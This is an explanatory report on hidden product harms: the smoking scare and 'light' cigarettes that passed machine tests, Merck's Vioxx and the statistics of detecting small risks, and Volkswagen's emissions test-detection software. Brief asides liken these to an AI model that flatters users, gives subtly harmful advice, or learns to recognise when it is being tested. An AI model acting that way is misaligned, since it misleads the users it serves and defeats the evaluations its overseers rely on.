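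Smoking fell more sharply after regulators ruled in 1967 that broadcasters who carried cigarette commercials also had to give time to warnings about smoking. The Office on Smoking and Health's *Cigarette Smoking in the United States, 1950-1978* cites an estimate that this airtime was worth $75 million. In the year before a survey in spring 1970, about 4% of American adults gave up smoking, twice the rate that a similar survey found in 1975. Congress then banned cigarette commercials from January 1971. Most of the warnings disappeared from prime time along with the commercials, and by 1973 consumption had risen by 4%, which some researchers blamed on the loss of the warnings.

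The timing makes the evidence for such explanations look stronger than it is. Researchers typically added a variable to their statistical models that equalled 1 in years of heavy anti-smoking publicity and 0 in other years. The Office on Smoking and Health points out that this method can show that something unusual happened in those years, but not that publicity caused it.

Total cigarette sales took even longer to fall. The population was growing and more women had started to smoke, so sales rose from 511 billion cigarettes in 1964 to a peak of 640 billion in 1981. By then, 31 years had passed since the first strong studies.

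Consumption per adult nearly halved between 1963 and 1998, and bad news about smoking was only one of several causes. Economists usually estimate that a 10% price increase, whether from a tax or from the companies, cuts cigarette consumption by about 4%. Workplace smoking bans also cut consumption by about three cigarettes a day among employees who continue to smoke.

Litigation reduced smoking largely by raising the price of cigarettes. In November 1998, the biggest tobacco companies settled lawsuits by 46 states and agreed to pay them about $206 billion over 25 years. They promptly raised prices by about 45 cents a pack, or roughly a fifth. The usual estimate of how smoking responds to price implies a fall of about 8% in consumption, and consumption fell by 7.6% in 1999. But much of the settlement money came from smokers, whom the companies had harmed.

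Some smokers later switched to other kinds of tobacco. According to CDC's *Consumption of Combustible and Smokeless Tobacco*, cigars and loose tobacco rose from 3.4% of the tobacco Americans smoked in 2000 to 11% in 2015. Total consumption of smoked tobacco per adult still fell by 44% over the period.

### Why smokers switched to filters

The scare of the early 1950s had a much larger effect on which cigarettes people bought than on how many. Customers quickly moved away from unfiltered cigarettes, which they thought were dangerous. *Consumption of Tobacco Products in the United States*, a chapter of the Surgeon General's 1964 report, gives the share of cigarettes made with filter tips as 1.3% in 1952, 27.6% in 1956 and 54.6% in 1962. If sales followed production, the average adult smoked about 44% fewer unfiltered cigarettes in 1958 than in 1952.

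This gave companies a reason to compete on safety. In 1953, one research director imagined what his company could do to its competitors with the first "cancer-free cigarette". Unlike the two asbestos makers who agreed to say as little as possible, he saw bad news about the product as an opportunity.

Smokers could not tell whether a cigarette was safer. They could see a white tip and feel that the smoke was milder on the throat, and a 1959 poll for Philip Morris found that their health concerns were mostly about throat irritation. A filter that made the smoke smoother would sell whether or not it prevented cancer, and if it failed to, nobody would know for decades. American mechanics, likewise, gave a newcomer a discount only on what she could judge. Users can also enjoy flattery from an AI model without knowing whether its advice is any good.

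Milder smoke may even have done harm, because it is easier to inhale deeply. *Filter presence and tipping paper color influence consumer perceptions of cigarettes* reports that smokers still rate unfiltered cigarettes as more dangerous than filtered ones, although long-term studies do not convincingly show that filters protect smokers. It also cites the Surgeon General's 2014 conclusion that the risk of some forms of lung cancer had risen over the previous 50 years, and that filters had probably contributed.

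### How "light" cigarettes passed the test

From 1967, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, published the amount of tar in each brand's smoke, as measured by a machine. Smokers could now compare brands on a number that an outside body had checked. This might have solved the problem of hidden quality if the test had measured what smokers themselves inhaled.

The machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a fixed length. A pad collected the tar. Manufacturers could lower the measured tar by making tiny holes around the filter, which let in fresh air with each puff and diluted the smoke.

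People smoke differently from the machine. Smokers used to a certain amount of nicotine tend to take larger or more frequent puffs from a diluted cigarette, smoke it further down, or smoke more cigarettes. Researchers call this compensation. Smokers also cover some of the ventilation holes with their fingers or lips, often without knowing the holes are there.

Suppose a regular cigarette delivers 15 milligrams of tar to both the machine and a particular smoker. A light version has holes that make half of each puff fresh air, so its official figure is 7.5 milligrams. The smoker covers half the holes, which reduces the fresh air to a quarter, and takes puffs that are a third larger. She inhales 15 × ¾ × 4⁄3 = 15 milligrams, the same as from the regular cigarette. In this invented example, two small changes in behaviour can cancel the whole improvement.

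The cigarette's design was enough to produce misleading test results because the smoking machine, unlike many smokers, never puffed more intensely to compensate for diluted smoke and never covered the filter's ventilation holes. Volkswagen's diesels, by contrast, used software to detect when they were being tested.

The average tar figure for American cigarettes fell from about 38 milligrams in the mid-1950s to about 12 in the late 1990s. If smokers had inhaled that much less tar, light cigarettes should have caused clearly less lung cancer. The American Cancer Society followed several hundred thousand people from 1982 to 1988. Men who smoked filter cigarettes with low or very low tar figures died of lung cancer at about the same rate as men who smoked medium-tar filter cigarettes, so the later switch to light cigarettes apparently brought no benefit. The rate was about 40% higher among men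 who smoked unfiltered, high-tar cigarettes. The first switch to filters may therefore have brought some benefit, although people who stayed with the strongest cigarettes may also have differed in other ways.

Many smokers nevertheless trusted what they felt. *The importance of the belief that "light" cigarettes are smoother* found that, among South Korean smokers surveyed who felt light cigarettes were smoother on the throat and chest, 36% wrongly believed both that these cigarettes were less harmful and that they delivered less tar, compared with 2% of those who did not find them smoother. The paper notes that 19% of smokers in the United States thought light cigarettes were less harmful.

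Light cigarettes could also have kept some people from quitting. The evidence for this is less clear, but in a New Zealand survey, *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound*, people who smoked light cigarettes were no more likely than other smokers to have tried to quit or to intend to quit.

### Addiction as a barrier to leaving

A smoker who learns that cigarettes cause cancer cannot avoid the harm by switching brands, as a decorator can with a paint that peels, because every brand has the same fault. The smoker has to overcome an addiction instead. Even in the year before spring 1970, when television carried many warnings about smoking, more than eight adults still smoked for every one who had recently quit.

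This makes *a*, the share of profit that a firm loses after exposure, much smaller in the earlier calculation of how much cheating reputation can deter. It also makes new customers especially valuable. Most American smokers start before the age of 21, and by the time they want to quit, many can't. Kessler's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* required the companies, in correcting their past statements, to address both the addictiveness of nicotine and their manipulation of cigarettes to deliver it.

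Addiction also helps explain why smokers compensated for lighter cigarettes, and why the companies could pass on the cost of the 1998 settlement. If a 20% price rise reduces sales by only 8%, a firm can recover a large bill from its remaining customers.

### Did smokers know the risk?

The economist Kip Viscusi has argued that smokers were not badly informed. Surveys had asked Americans how many of 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoked, and the average answer was far above the true figure. In a later survey of 14- and 15-year-olds, the average answer was 61. If people overestimate the danger and smoke anyway, perhaps they think the pleasure is worth the risk, in which case their loyalty as customers would not show that reputation had failed.

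Krosnick, Malhotra and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptions of health risks of cigarette smoking*, objected that these surveys had asked about the risk to smokers but not the risk to non-smokers. They asked people to imagine 1,000 adults who had never smoked and 1,000 who had smoked a pack a day for 20 years from the age of 20. They used British data to estimate the true risk of lung cancer at about 0.4% for the non-smokers and 3% for the smokers, a relative risk of about 7.

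In their first survey, 99.5% of current and former smokers overestimated the smokers' risk of lung cancer, but most also greatly overestimated the non-smokers' risk. Someone who says 200 of the non-smokers and 500 of the smokers will get lung cancer has exaggerated both figures, yet thinks smoking makes the disease only 2.5 times as likely. The median relative risk implied by respondents' answers was also 2.5, and about three quarters of respondents implied a figure below 7.

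In all three surveys by Krosnick and colleagues, people who perceived a higher relative risk were more likely to have quit, by 14 to 18 percentage points between the lower and upper quarters of the answers. People's estimates of the risk to smokers, taken alone, did not predict quitting in the same way. This supports the view that smokers underestimated the danger in the way that mattered for quitting. But Krosnick and colleagues acknowledge that people may also adjust their beliefs to justify what they have already done, so the link does not prove that better information would have made more people quit.

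One problem for Viscusi's critics is that lung cancer is only one of the ways cigarettes kill. About half of lifelong smokers die from smoking, so a person who thinks half of them get lung cancer overestimates the risk of that disease but is nearly right about the overall risk of death. But smokers may believe that smoking for life is this dangerous and still expect to stop in time themselves, and many underestimate how hard stopping will be.

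The argument that smokers knew the risk is weakest for the years when the companies worked hardest to create doubt. In January 1954, the month of the Frank Statement, 41% of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. By 1999, 92% said so. In a 1970 survey for RJ Reynolds, six years after the Surgeon General's report, 68% of smokers agreed that smoking in moderation was safe or did not know whether it was.

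## Vioxx: a small rise in a common illness

Doll and Hill needed only about 1,400 patients to link smoking to lung cancer, because smoking multiplies the risk many times over. Vioxx, a painkiller that the American company Merck sold from May 1999 to September 2004, raised the risk of heart attacks by much less, and heart attacks are common even among people who never took it. The harm came to light after only about five years, far sooner than with asbestos or cigarettes. But in that time Americans filled more than 100 million prescriptions for Vioxx, and neither they nor their doctors could have noticed the harm from their own experience.

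### What the drug was for

Many people with arthritis take painkillers every day for years. Older drugs such as ibuprofen and naproxen block COX-2, an enzyme that contributes to pain and swelling. They also block COX-1, an enzyme that helps protect the stomach, so they can cause ulcers and bleeding. Gurkirpal Singh, a rheumatologist at Stanford, had estimated that the bleeding led to about 103,000 hospital admissions and 16,500 deaths a year. He repeated the figures after Vioxx's withdrawal at a Senate Finance Committee hearing, *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004).

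Vioxx (rofecoxib) blocks only COX-2. It relieved pain no better than the older drugs, but it was easier on the stomach. Singh found that stomach bleeds in the United States fell significantly after Vioxx and a similar drug, Celebrex, came on the market.

The same selectivity can make blood clot more easily. COX-1 helps blood cells called platelets clump together, while COX-2 helps the body make prostacyclin, which stops them from clumping. Vioxx reduced prostacyclin but did not reduce the platelets' ability to clump. A clot in an artery that supplies the heart causes a heart attack.

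A patient on Vioxx could tell whether her knees hurt less and whether her stomach was upset. If she had a heart attack, it looked like any other. Mesothelioma points to asbestos, but a heart attack has many causes, and age, smoking and high blood pressure were more obvious explanations than an arthritis pill. In one study, 42% of Vioxx users already had a history of major cardiovascular disease.

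Her doctor would have found the harm almost as hard to detect. Suppose patients like her have a 1% chance of a heart attack each year, and Vioxx raises that risk by 43%, as a later analysis estimated. A doctor with 100 of these patients on Vioxx would see an average of 1.43 heart attacks a year instead of one, or about four extra in ten years. Of every 143 heart attacks among users, 100 would have happened anyway, and the doctor could not tell which 43 the drug had caused.

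### How many people a trial needs

In this example, the relative risk (the rate among users divided by the rate among comparable non-users) is 1.43. A user's yearly risk rises by 0.43 percentage points.

Researchers could look for the increase by randomly giving people either Vioxx or a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient. The two groups will differ a little by chance, so researchers usually call a difference significant only if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. They also want a good chance, typically 80%, of detecting a real effect. If *p*₁ is the yearly risk without the drug and *p*₂ the risk with it, a one-year trial needs about this many people in each group:

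*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. With risks of 1% and 1.43%, *n* is about 10,200. With that many people in each group, we would expect 102 heart attacks on placebo and 146 on Vioxx. The table gives the numbers for other relative risks, again with a placebo risk of 1% a year.

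| Relative risk | Extra heart attacks per 1,000 users a year | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 280 |
| 2 | 10 | 2,300 |
| 1.43 | 4.3 | 10,200 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 163,000 |

Merck's early trials were much too small to detect a small rise in a common illness. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx, only about 750 people had taken 12.5 or 25 milligrams a day for more than a year. In the six-week trials, 12 of 1,631 people on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 1 of 412 on placebo. The rate was three times as high on Vioxx, but one more case on placebo would have halved that ratio. The FDA's reviewer noticed the difference and wrote that more data were needed to settle the question.

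David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, became worried about Vioxx in late 2000. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*, Graham (2004) said that a drug can cause a national disaster if millions of people use it and it even slightly raises the rate of a fairly common illness. About two million people were taking Vioxx when Merck withdrew it. With the assumed figures, they would have had 8,600 extra heart attacks a year. Even a relative risk of 1.1, which almost no trial could detect, would have meant 2,000 extra heart attacks a year.

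An AI model could do harm in the same way. If its advice raised the share of tenants who lose their deposits from 10% to 11%, researchers would need about 15,000 tenants in each group to detect the change.

### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

In January 1999, Merck started a trial called VIGOR to test whether Vioxx prevented serious stomach problems. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues reported the results in *Comparison of upper gastrointestinal toxicity of rofecoxib and naproxen* (2000). They randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to take either naproxen or a high dose of Vioxx (50 milligrams a day), and followed them for about nine months. Vioxx roughly halved the rate of ulcers, bleeding and similar events, from 4.5 to 2.1 per 100 patients a year. But 0.4% of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

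Either Vioxx caused heart attacks, naproxen prevented them, or both. A placebo group would have helped settle this, but it would have left people with rheumatoid arthritis in pain. Bombardier and colleagues presented the result as a lower risk on naproxen, and Merck promoted the explanation that naproxen prevented heart attacks.

The explanation had some basis, because naproxen, like aspirin, makes platelets less sticky. But the full data showed five times as many heart attacks on Vioxx as on naproxen, so naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to account for the difference. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, pointed out at the Senate Finance Committee hearing that Merck's scientists had estimated that aspirin reduced heart attacks by only 25 to 30%.

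The published article also left out three heart attacks, all among patients on Vioxx. *Expression of Concern*, by the journal's editors (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), corrected the count to 20 on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, which raised the relative risk from 4.25 to 5. A memorandum obtained in the later lawsuits showed that at least two of the trial's authors had known about the three cases more than four months before publication. The FDA made the fuller data public in 2001, so the omission did not hide the cases for long.

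Psaty calculated from the results that if 1,000 patients took Vioxx instead of naproxen for a year, about 24 fewer would have a serious stomach problem and six more would have a heart attack. Patients usually recover fully from the stomach problems, but about a quarter of heart attacks are fatal. VIGOR also excluded people who took aspirin to protect their hearts. Naproxen users in one ordinary population had heart attacks about eight times as often as those in the trial, so for many real patients, Vioxx might have caused more heart attacks than it prevented stomach problems.

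Singh and the FDA disagreed about why Merck left such patients out. Singh, who had read internal emails from 1997, said Merck scientists were looking for trial designs in which the heart problem would not show. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, said Merck left them out because aspirin itself causes stomach bleeding and would have confused the comparison. Both reasons may have played a part, since one of the emails included a warning that heart attacks among patients not taking aspirin could "kill the drug".

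### The label change and the studies of medical records

The FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000, and its outside advisers discussed them in February 2001. That September, the agency told Merck that its claim of a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile" was "simply incomprehensible". The label did not change until April 2002. The new label gave the heart attack figures under "Precautions", not in the more prominent "Warnings" section, and advised against long-term use of the high dose. Kweder defended the label as a full account of what the FDA knew at the time. According to Graham, the change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

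Meanwhile, researchers were comparing the medical records of people on different painkillers. Some found no extra heart attacks among Vioxx users, while others found more, mainly at the high dose. Such studies are hard to interpret because doctors do not choose drugs at random. If they give Vioxx to frailer patients, for example, its users will have more heart attacks even if the drug is harmless.

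One of the largest of these studies used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health care organisation with six million members. Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, identified 8,143 people who had suffered a heart attack or sudden cardiac death after being prescribed a painkiller of this type. They matched each case with up to four similar people and compared the drugs they were taking. The odds of serious heart disease were 47% higher for people taking standard-dose Vioxx than for those taking Celebrex, and 3.6 times as high for those taking high-dose Vioxx. Both estimates were imprecise. The first was just short of statistical significance, and the second plausibly ranged from 1.3 to 10. Naproxen users had no lower risk than people who had stopped taking such painkillers, which was further evidence against Merck's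 explanation.

The work took nearly three years. When Graham presented early results in August 2004, he concluded that nobody should take the high dose. He testified that managers pressed him to change that conclusion. Kweder said that colleagues had raised scientific concerns and that Graham had revised his conclusions voluntarily.

Merck could have settled the question with a large trial designed to measure heart attacks. Singh cited a New York Times report that the company had considered one. A slide for senior executives said there was "no compelling marketing need" for it and that the message implied by running it was "not favorable". If doctors would see a safety trial itself as a sign of danger, a company that worries about its reputation has a reason not to run one.

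### APPROVe and the withdrawal

The decisive evidence on Vioxx's cardiovascular risk came from APPROVe, a trial designed to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues describe the trial in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*. They gave 2,586 people either 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day or a placebo. Forty-six people on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or other events caused by clots, compared with 26 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92. Nobody in the trial had been assigned naproxen, so naproxen could not explain the difference.

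The trial was barely large enough to detect this increase, and Singh called the discovery "a lucky break for patients". By the earlier formula, researchers need to follow about 3,400 people in each group for a year to detect it, and APPROVe had the equivalent of about 3,100 on Vioxx and 3,300 on placebo. If the relative risk had been 1.43, the trial would have needed about 13,000 in each group and would probably have missed the harm.

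The trial's safety monitoring board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004. KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns* quotes Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, as saying that the company could probably have kept selling the drug with a new label. He said Merck chose not to because patients had alternatives and the data raised questions.

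### Whether the harm could have been found sooner

Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, argued that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. They combined the results of 18 randomised trials in the order the data became available, a method called cumulative meta-analysis. By the end of 2000, the trials included 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks, and the relative risk of a heart attack on rofecoxib was 2.3. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, was 1.2 to 4.3.

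VIGOR supplied nearly half of those heart attacks, so the result still depended heavily on a comparison with naproxen. In the trials that compared Vioxx with a placebo, the relative risk was close to 1, but there were so few heart attacks that a threefold increase was also within the margin of error. Jüni and colleagues therefore reviewed 11 studies of naproxen's effect on the heart, which together suggested that it prevented about 14% of heart attacks, far too few to explain the VIGOR result.

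Joseph Ross and five colleagues later pooled only trials that used a placebo. Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been Identified Sooner* summarises their analysis of 30 trials with 20,152 participants. They counted deaths from any cause as well as heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by clots.

| Data available by | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
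|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93–5.81 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00–1.96 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07–1.80 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16–1.76 |

Outsiders could not have done this analysis in 2001. According to MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?*, six of the trials were unpublished and became known only through lawsuits. Merck replied that the analysis "used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions". All six authors had worked as paid consultants for people suing the company.

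Those payments are a reason for caution, but Jüni and colleagues had public Swiss funding and reached a similar conclusion, and Merck's own trial found a larger effect. The timing is less certain. The June 2001 result was barely statistically significant, and repeating a test whenever new data arrive will sometimes produce a false alarm. The result was a strong reason to start a large heart trial in 2001, but a weaker reason to withdraw the drug immediately.

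### How many people Vioxx harmed

Graham told the Senate that his Kaiser study implied nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He thought that 88,000 to 139,000 was a more realistic range and that 30 to 40% of those people had probably died.

The two estimates differ mainly in their assumed relative risk. Americans took Vioxx for a total of about 7.3 million years, if a typical prescription lasted 25 days. At 7.9 heart attacks per 1,000 people a year, the lower of the two ordinary rates behind Graham's range, those users would have had about 58,000 heart attacks without the drug. Merck's trials suggested that the standard dose doubled the risk and the high dose multiplied it by five. About 18% of prescriptions were for the high dose, so those increases would add roughly 88,000 cases. If Vioxx raised everyone's risk by 43%, it would add only about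 25,000.

FDA scientists questioned the design and statistics of Graham's study. Merck maintained that the risk began only after 18 months of use. Many people took the drug for less time than that, so the total would be much smaller if Merck was right. Bresalier and colleagues had found similar rates in both groups for the first 18 months, but few people had heart attacks in that period, so an early increase could easily have gone unnoticed. The trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), found the data compatible with a risk that rose early and lasted for a year after people stopped taking the drug.

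### How customers and investors reacted

Vioxx had sales of $2.5 billion in 2003, three years after the VIGOR article. Merck spent $160 million advertising it directly to consumers. The patient took the pill, but a doctor chose it and an insurer often paid for it. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, spent more than $1 billion on Vioxx.

Some expert buyers did react. The drug selection committee at Group Health Cooperative, a health plan, studied the VIGOR results and decided not to add Vioxx to its list. The Vindicator's *Merck recalls Vioxx; stock price plunges* reports that sales fell by 18% in the second quarter of 2004, partly because of growing safety concerns. Reputation had some effect before the withdrawal, but it worked slowly, and Merck was still selling $653 million of Vioxx a quarter.

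Merck withdrew Vioxx, one of its most important products, within days of APPROVe showing the harm, without an order from any regulator. It had good reason to fear lawsuits and the loss of doctors' trust in its other drugs. CNN/Money's *Merck yanks arthritis drug Vioxx* (2004) reports that Merck's shares fell by nearly 27% on the day of the withdrawal, wiping out $25 billion. That was ten times the drug's annual sales, so investors were probably expecting more than the loss of Vioxx. It is unclear how much of the fall was reputational loss, because nobody knew then how large the lost sales and legal costs would be.

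In November 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits, less than two years of Vioxx sales at the 2003 rate. Individual claimants had a difficult case to prove, because civil courts generally require them to show that a product more likely than not caused the injury. With a relative risk of 1.43, the chance that Vioxx caused a particular user's heart attack is 0.43 ÷ 1.43, or 30%. The chance exceeds 50% only when the relative risk is above 2. On statistics alone, a company could therefore cause thousands of heart attacks without any victim being able to show that the product probably caused hers.

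### Drug surveillance since Vioxx

In 2004, the FDA relied largely on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. Psaty told the senators that such reports can reveal only rare, serious problems unrelated to the illness being treated. A doctor may well ask what a young patient has been taking when her liver fails, but will rarely ask after a heart attack at 70. Rare conditions still stand out more easily. In November 2026, for example, the FDA warned that GLP-1 drugs, taken for diabetes and weight loss, can cause a rare eye condition, as RAPS's *Senate HELP to vote on Overton, FDA shelves CNPV, and more* reports.

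In 2007, Congress required companies to publish trial results, generally within one or two years of finishing a trial, so an analysis like Ross's should no longer have to wait for a lawsuit. It also told the FDA to search actively for harm, which led to the creation of Sentinel. The Sentinel Initiative's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* describes Sentinel as a national system built around one of the largest databases of insurance claims for studying drug safety. Some of the claims are linked to electronic health records, according to the Initiative's *Drug Studies*. Analysts can now compare heart attack rates among users of two drugs even if no doctor has reported a problem.

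In a meeting with drug companies, the FDA said that Sentinel had completed 784 analyses since 2016 and contributed to 12 label changes and one product withdrawal. Regulators do use the system, but those figures don't measure how many harms it misses. Insurance claims usually record a prescription and a heart attack, but often not whether the patient smokes or buys aspirin at a supermarket. A larger database reduces random error but doesn't remove the bias from those missing details. Sentinel would probably have found the danger of high-dose Vioxx faster than the Kaiser study did, but it would struggle to tell whether a 10% increase in heart attacks came from the drug or from slight differences in who takes it.

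In March 2026 the FDA also launched a single system for side-effect reports to replace its older ones, which it called "outdated and fragmented" (Oncology Practice Management, *FDA Launches Unified Adverse Event Monitoring System to Enhance Transparency and Efficiency*, 2026). The new system makes reports easier to search, but someone still has to suspect a drug before reporting it. Both systems also need staff to follow up what they find. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency was still recovering from a mass departure of staff the year before.

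## Volkswagen diesels: a product that behaved differently under test

Volkswagen knew that its "clean diesel" cars broke American pollution limits before it sold the first one in the United States, because its engineers had written software to hide this from regulators. The strongest evidence against Vioxx, by contrast, appeared only after Merck had started selling it. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, starting in 2008. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that help to form smog and fine particles. The cheating went unexposed for about seven years, and its discovery did not begin with a driver's complaint.

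### How the software recognised the test

American regulators test a car's emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The car follows a fixed schedule of speeds so results from different cars can be compared. The schedule is public, which is fair to manufacturers but also lets them write software that detects when a car is following it.

In the statement of facts in its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars behaved differently under test. In 2006, its engineers realised that they could not build a diesel engine that met the new American NOx limit and also attracted enough buyers. They borrowed an idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, and used software that could recognise the official test schedule. When it did, the car ran its emission controls properly. Otherwise, the car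 switched to a setting in which the controls reduced emissions much less. Some engineers objected that autumn, but a senior manager told them to go ahead and not to get caught.

The dirtier setting benefited buyers, so a driver who cared only about her own car had no reason to prefer the clean one. The 3.0-litre cars cleaned their exhaust with AdBlue, a mixture of urea and water. Using less of it on the road allowed the cars to have a smaller AdBlue tank and a larger boot, and to go longer between services. In the 2.0-litre cars, the dirtier setting put less stress on the exhaust system.

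In 2012, parts began to fail in some of the 2.0-litre cars, a fault that drivers could notice. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in the clean setting on ordinary roads, and that the extra stress was damaging them. They fixed the fault by making the cheating more precise. They reprogrammed the cars to start in the dirty setting and switch to the clean one only when they detected a test. They also made the software check the steering wheel, which stays still on a dynamometer. Volkswagen installed the new software in existing cars during maintenance and told customers that it was an improvement.

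Volkswagen's engineers had to write this test detection deliberately, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

### Three cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted in ordinary driving. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report that the university proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

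Thompson, Carder and colleagues used the money to test three cars on Californian highways, city streets and mountain roads, with portable equipment on board to measure the exhaust (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). They had first checked the cars for fault codes and found none. Two of the cars also went through the official test at the state regulator's laboratory. The table compares the cars' NOx emissions with the legal limit.

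| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the laboratory | About half the limit | About a third of the limit | Not tested |
| On the five test routes | 15–35 times the limit | 5–20 times the limit | Within the limit, except about 10 times on mountain roads |

Car A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as in the laboratory. Cold engines could not explain the difference, because they normally emit more NOx than warm ones and only the laboratory test included a cold start.

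The researchers also drove Car B nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit, but met the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour. A short road test on a flat highway could therefore have missed the problem. It is also hard to set a fair pass mark for road tests when results vary this much with hills and traffic, which is one argument for a fixed laboratory schedule despite its weakness.

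Thompson and colleagues identified the three cars only by letter and confined their conclusions to them. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that the two high-emitting cars were Volkswagens. The measurements did not prove that anyone had cheated. Car C also exceeded the limit on mountain roads, and ICCT (2015) points out that carmakers can use legal loopholes to pass official tests with cars that pollute more on the road.

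Hundreds of thousands of people had driven these cars by then, but none of them could have detected the excess emissions without special equipment. Finding them required a different test and someone willing to fund it. One of the researchers, Thiruvengadam (2019), wrote that "serendipity played a major role".

### From the road test to the admission

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. In April, colleagues gave a manager a presentation on what getting caught might cost, including substantial fines for each car. Managers decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate.

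The California Air Resources Board (CARB) worked with the EPA to find an explanation. It asked Volkswagen increasingly detailed questions and ran its own tests. Volkswagen blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and offered repairs that did not address the real cause. In March 2015, Audi employees told CARB that the 3.0-litre cars did not have the same problem. CARB approved the new models the next day, although they also contained cheating software.

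Volkswagen could not sell a new model without the regulators' approval, which gave them a form of pressure that no customer had. They threatened to withhold approval from the 2016 cars. On 19 August 2015, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed his superiors and told the California regulator that some cars treated their exhaust differently on a dynamometer. A manager formally admitted the cheating on 3 September. The public learned of it on 18 September, when the EPA accused the company of breaking the Clean Air Act (California Air Resources Board, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*).

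### Who the exhaust harmed

Alexander and Schwandt (2019), in *The Impact of Car Pollution on Infant and Child Health*, estimated the harm by tracking the spread of cars with emissions-cheating software across American counties. They compared car registrations with air measurements, birth records and hospital data. About a tenth of the cars were Fiat Chrysler diesels, which the EPA later found to contain software similar to Volkswagen's.

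A single cheating Volkswagen emitted as much NOx as 44 to 150 typical new petrol cars. If one car in every thousand was a cheating diesel, the effect was therefore like adding 43 to 149 petrol cars, or increasing car pollution by 4% to 15%. For each additional cheating car per 1,000 cars, Alexander and Schwandt found that:

- Air quality readings for fine particles worsened by 2.0%.
- The share of babies born weighing less than 2.5 kilograms rose by 1.9%.
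- Emergency visits for asthma among young children rose by 8.0%, in the five states with data.

In the published version of the paper, Alexander and Schwandt (2022) also report a 1.7% rise in infant mortality.

People who bought these diesels tended to live in richer counties, where newborns' health might have differed for other reasons. Alexander and Schwandt checked this using petrol versions of the same models, which sold in similar places but met the emissions limits. The number of those cars in a county had no effect on air quality or newborns' health.

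Alexander and Schwandt estimate that the cheating cars caused 38,611 additional low-weight births between 2008 and 2015, or one for every 16 cars sold. That is surprisingly high, since it implies an effect of pollution on births four to eight times as large as in studies that simply compare more and less polluted places. They attribute the difference mostly to poor pollution measurements in those studies. The comparison with petrol cars is good evidence that the cheating cars did harm, but the exact number is much less certain.

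No parent or doctor could have noticed this harm. If 6% of babies normally have a low birth weight, researchers would need nearly 700,000 births in each group to reliably detect a 1.9% increase in that rate, by the formula used for Vioxx. Drivers breathed some of the exhaust, but so did their neighbours, and refusing to buy a Volkswagen did not protect a family from it.

### What Volkswagen paid

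The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists the main American penalties and settlements up to January 2017.

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement over the 2.0-litre cars | $14.7 billion |
| Settlement over the 3.0-litre cars | $1.0 billion |
| Criminal penalty | $2.8 billion |
| Civil penalties | $1.5 billion |

These add up to $20 billion. Alexander and Schwandt put the total at about $25 billion by June 2019, counting fines and compensation to owners. That is roughly $42,000 for each car sold in the United States, which must be many times the profit Volkswagen made on it.

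The two settlements included nearly $3 billion for projects to reduce environmental damage. The announcement mentions no payments to people whose health the exhaust harmed. Car owners could show that their cars were not as advertised, but a mother could not trace her baby's low weight to a Volkswagen.

Volkswagen also agreed to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed them. Road testing removes the advantage of recognising the laboratory schedule, unless the software can recognise the road test too.

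### What buyers punished and what regulators punished

The EPA's announcement didn't change how the cars drove, but buyers became less willing to own them. Ater and Yoseph's *The Impact of Environmental Fraud on the Used Car Market* reports that in Israel, sales of the affected used cars fell by 18% and their resale prices by 6%.

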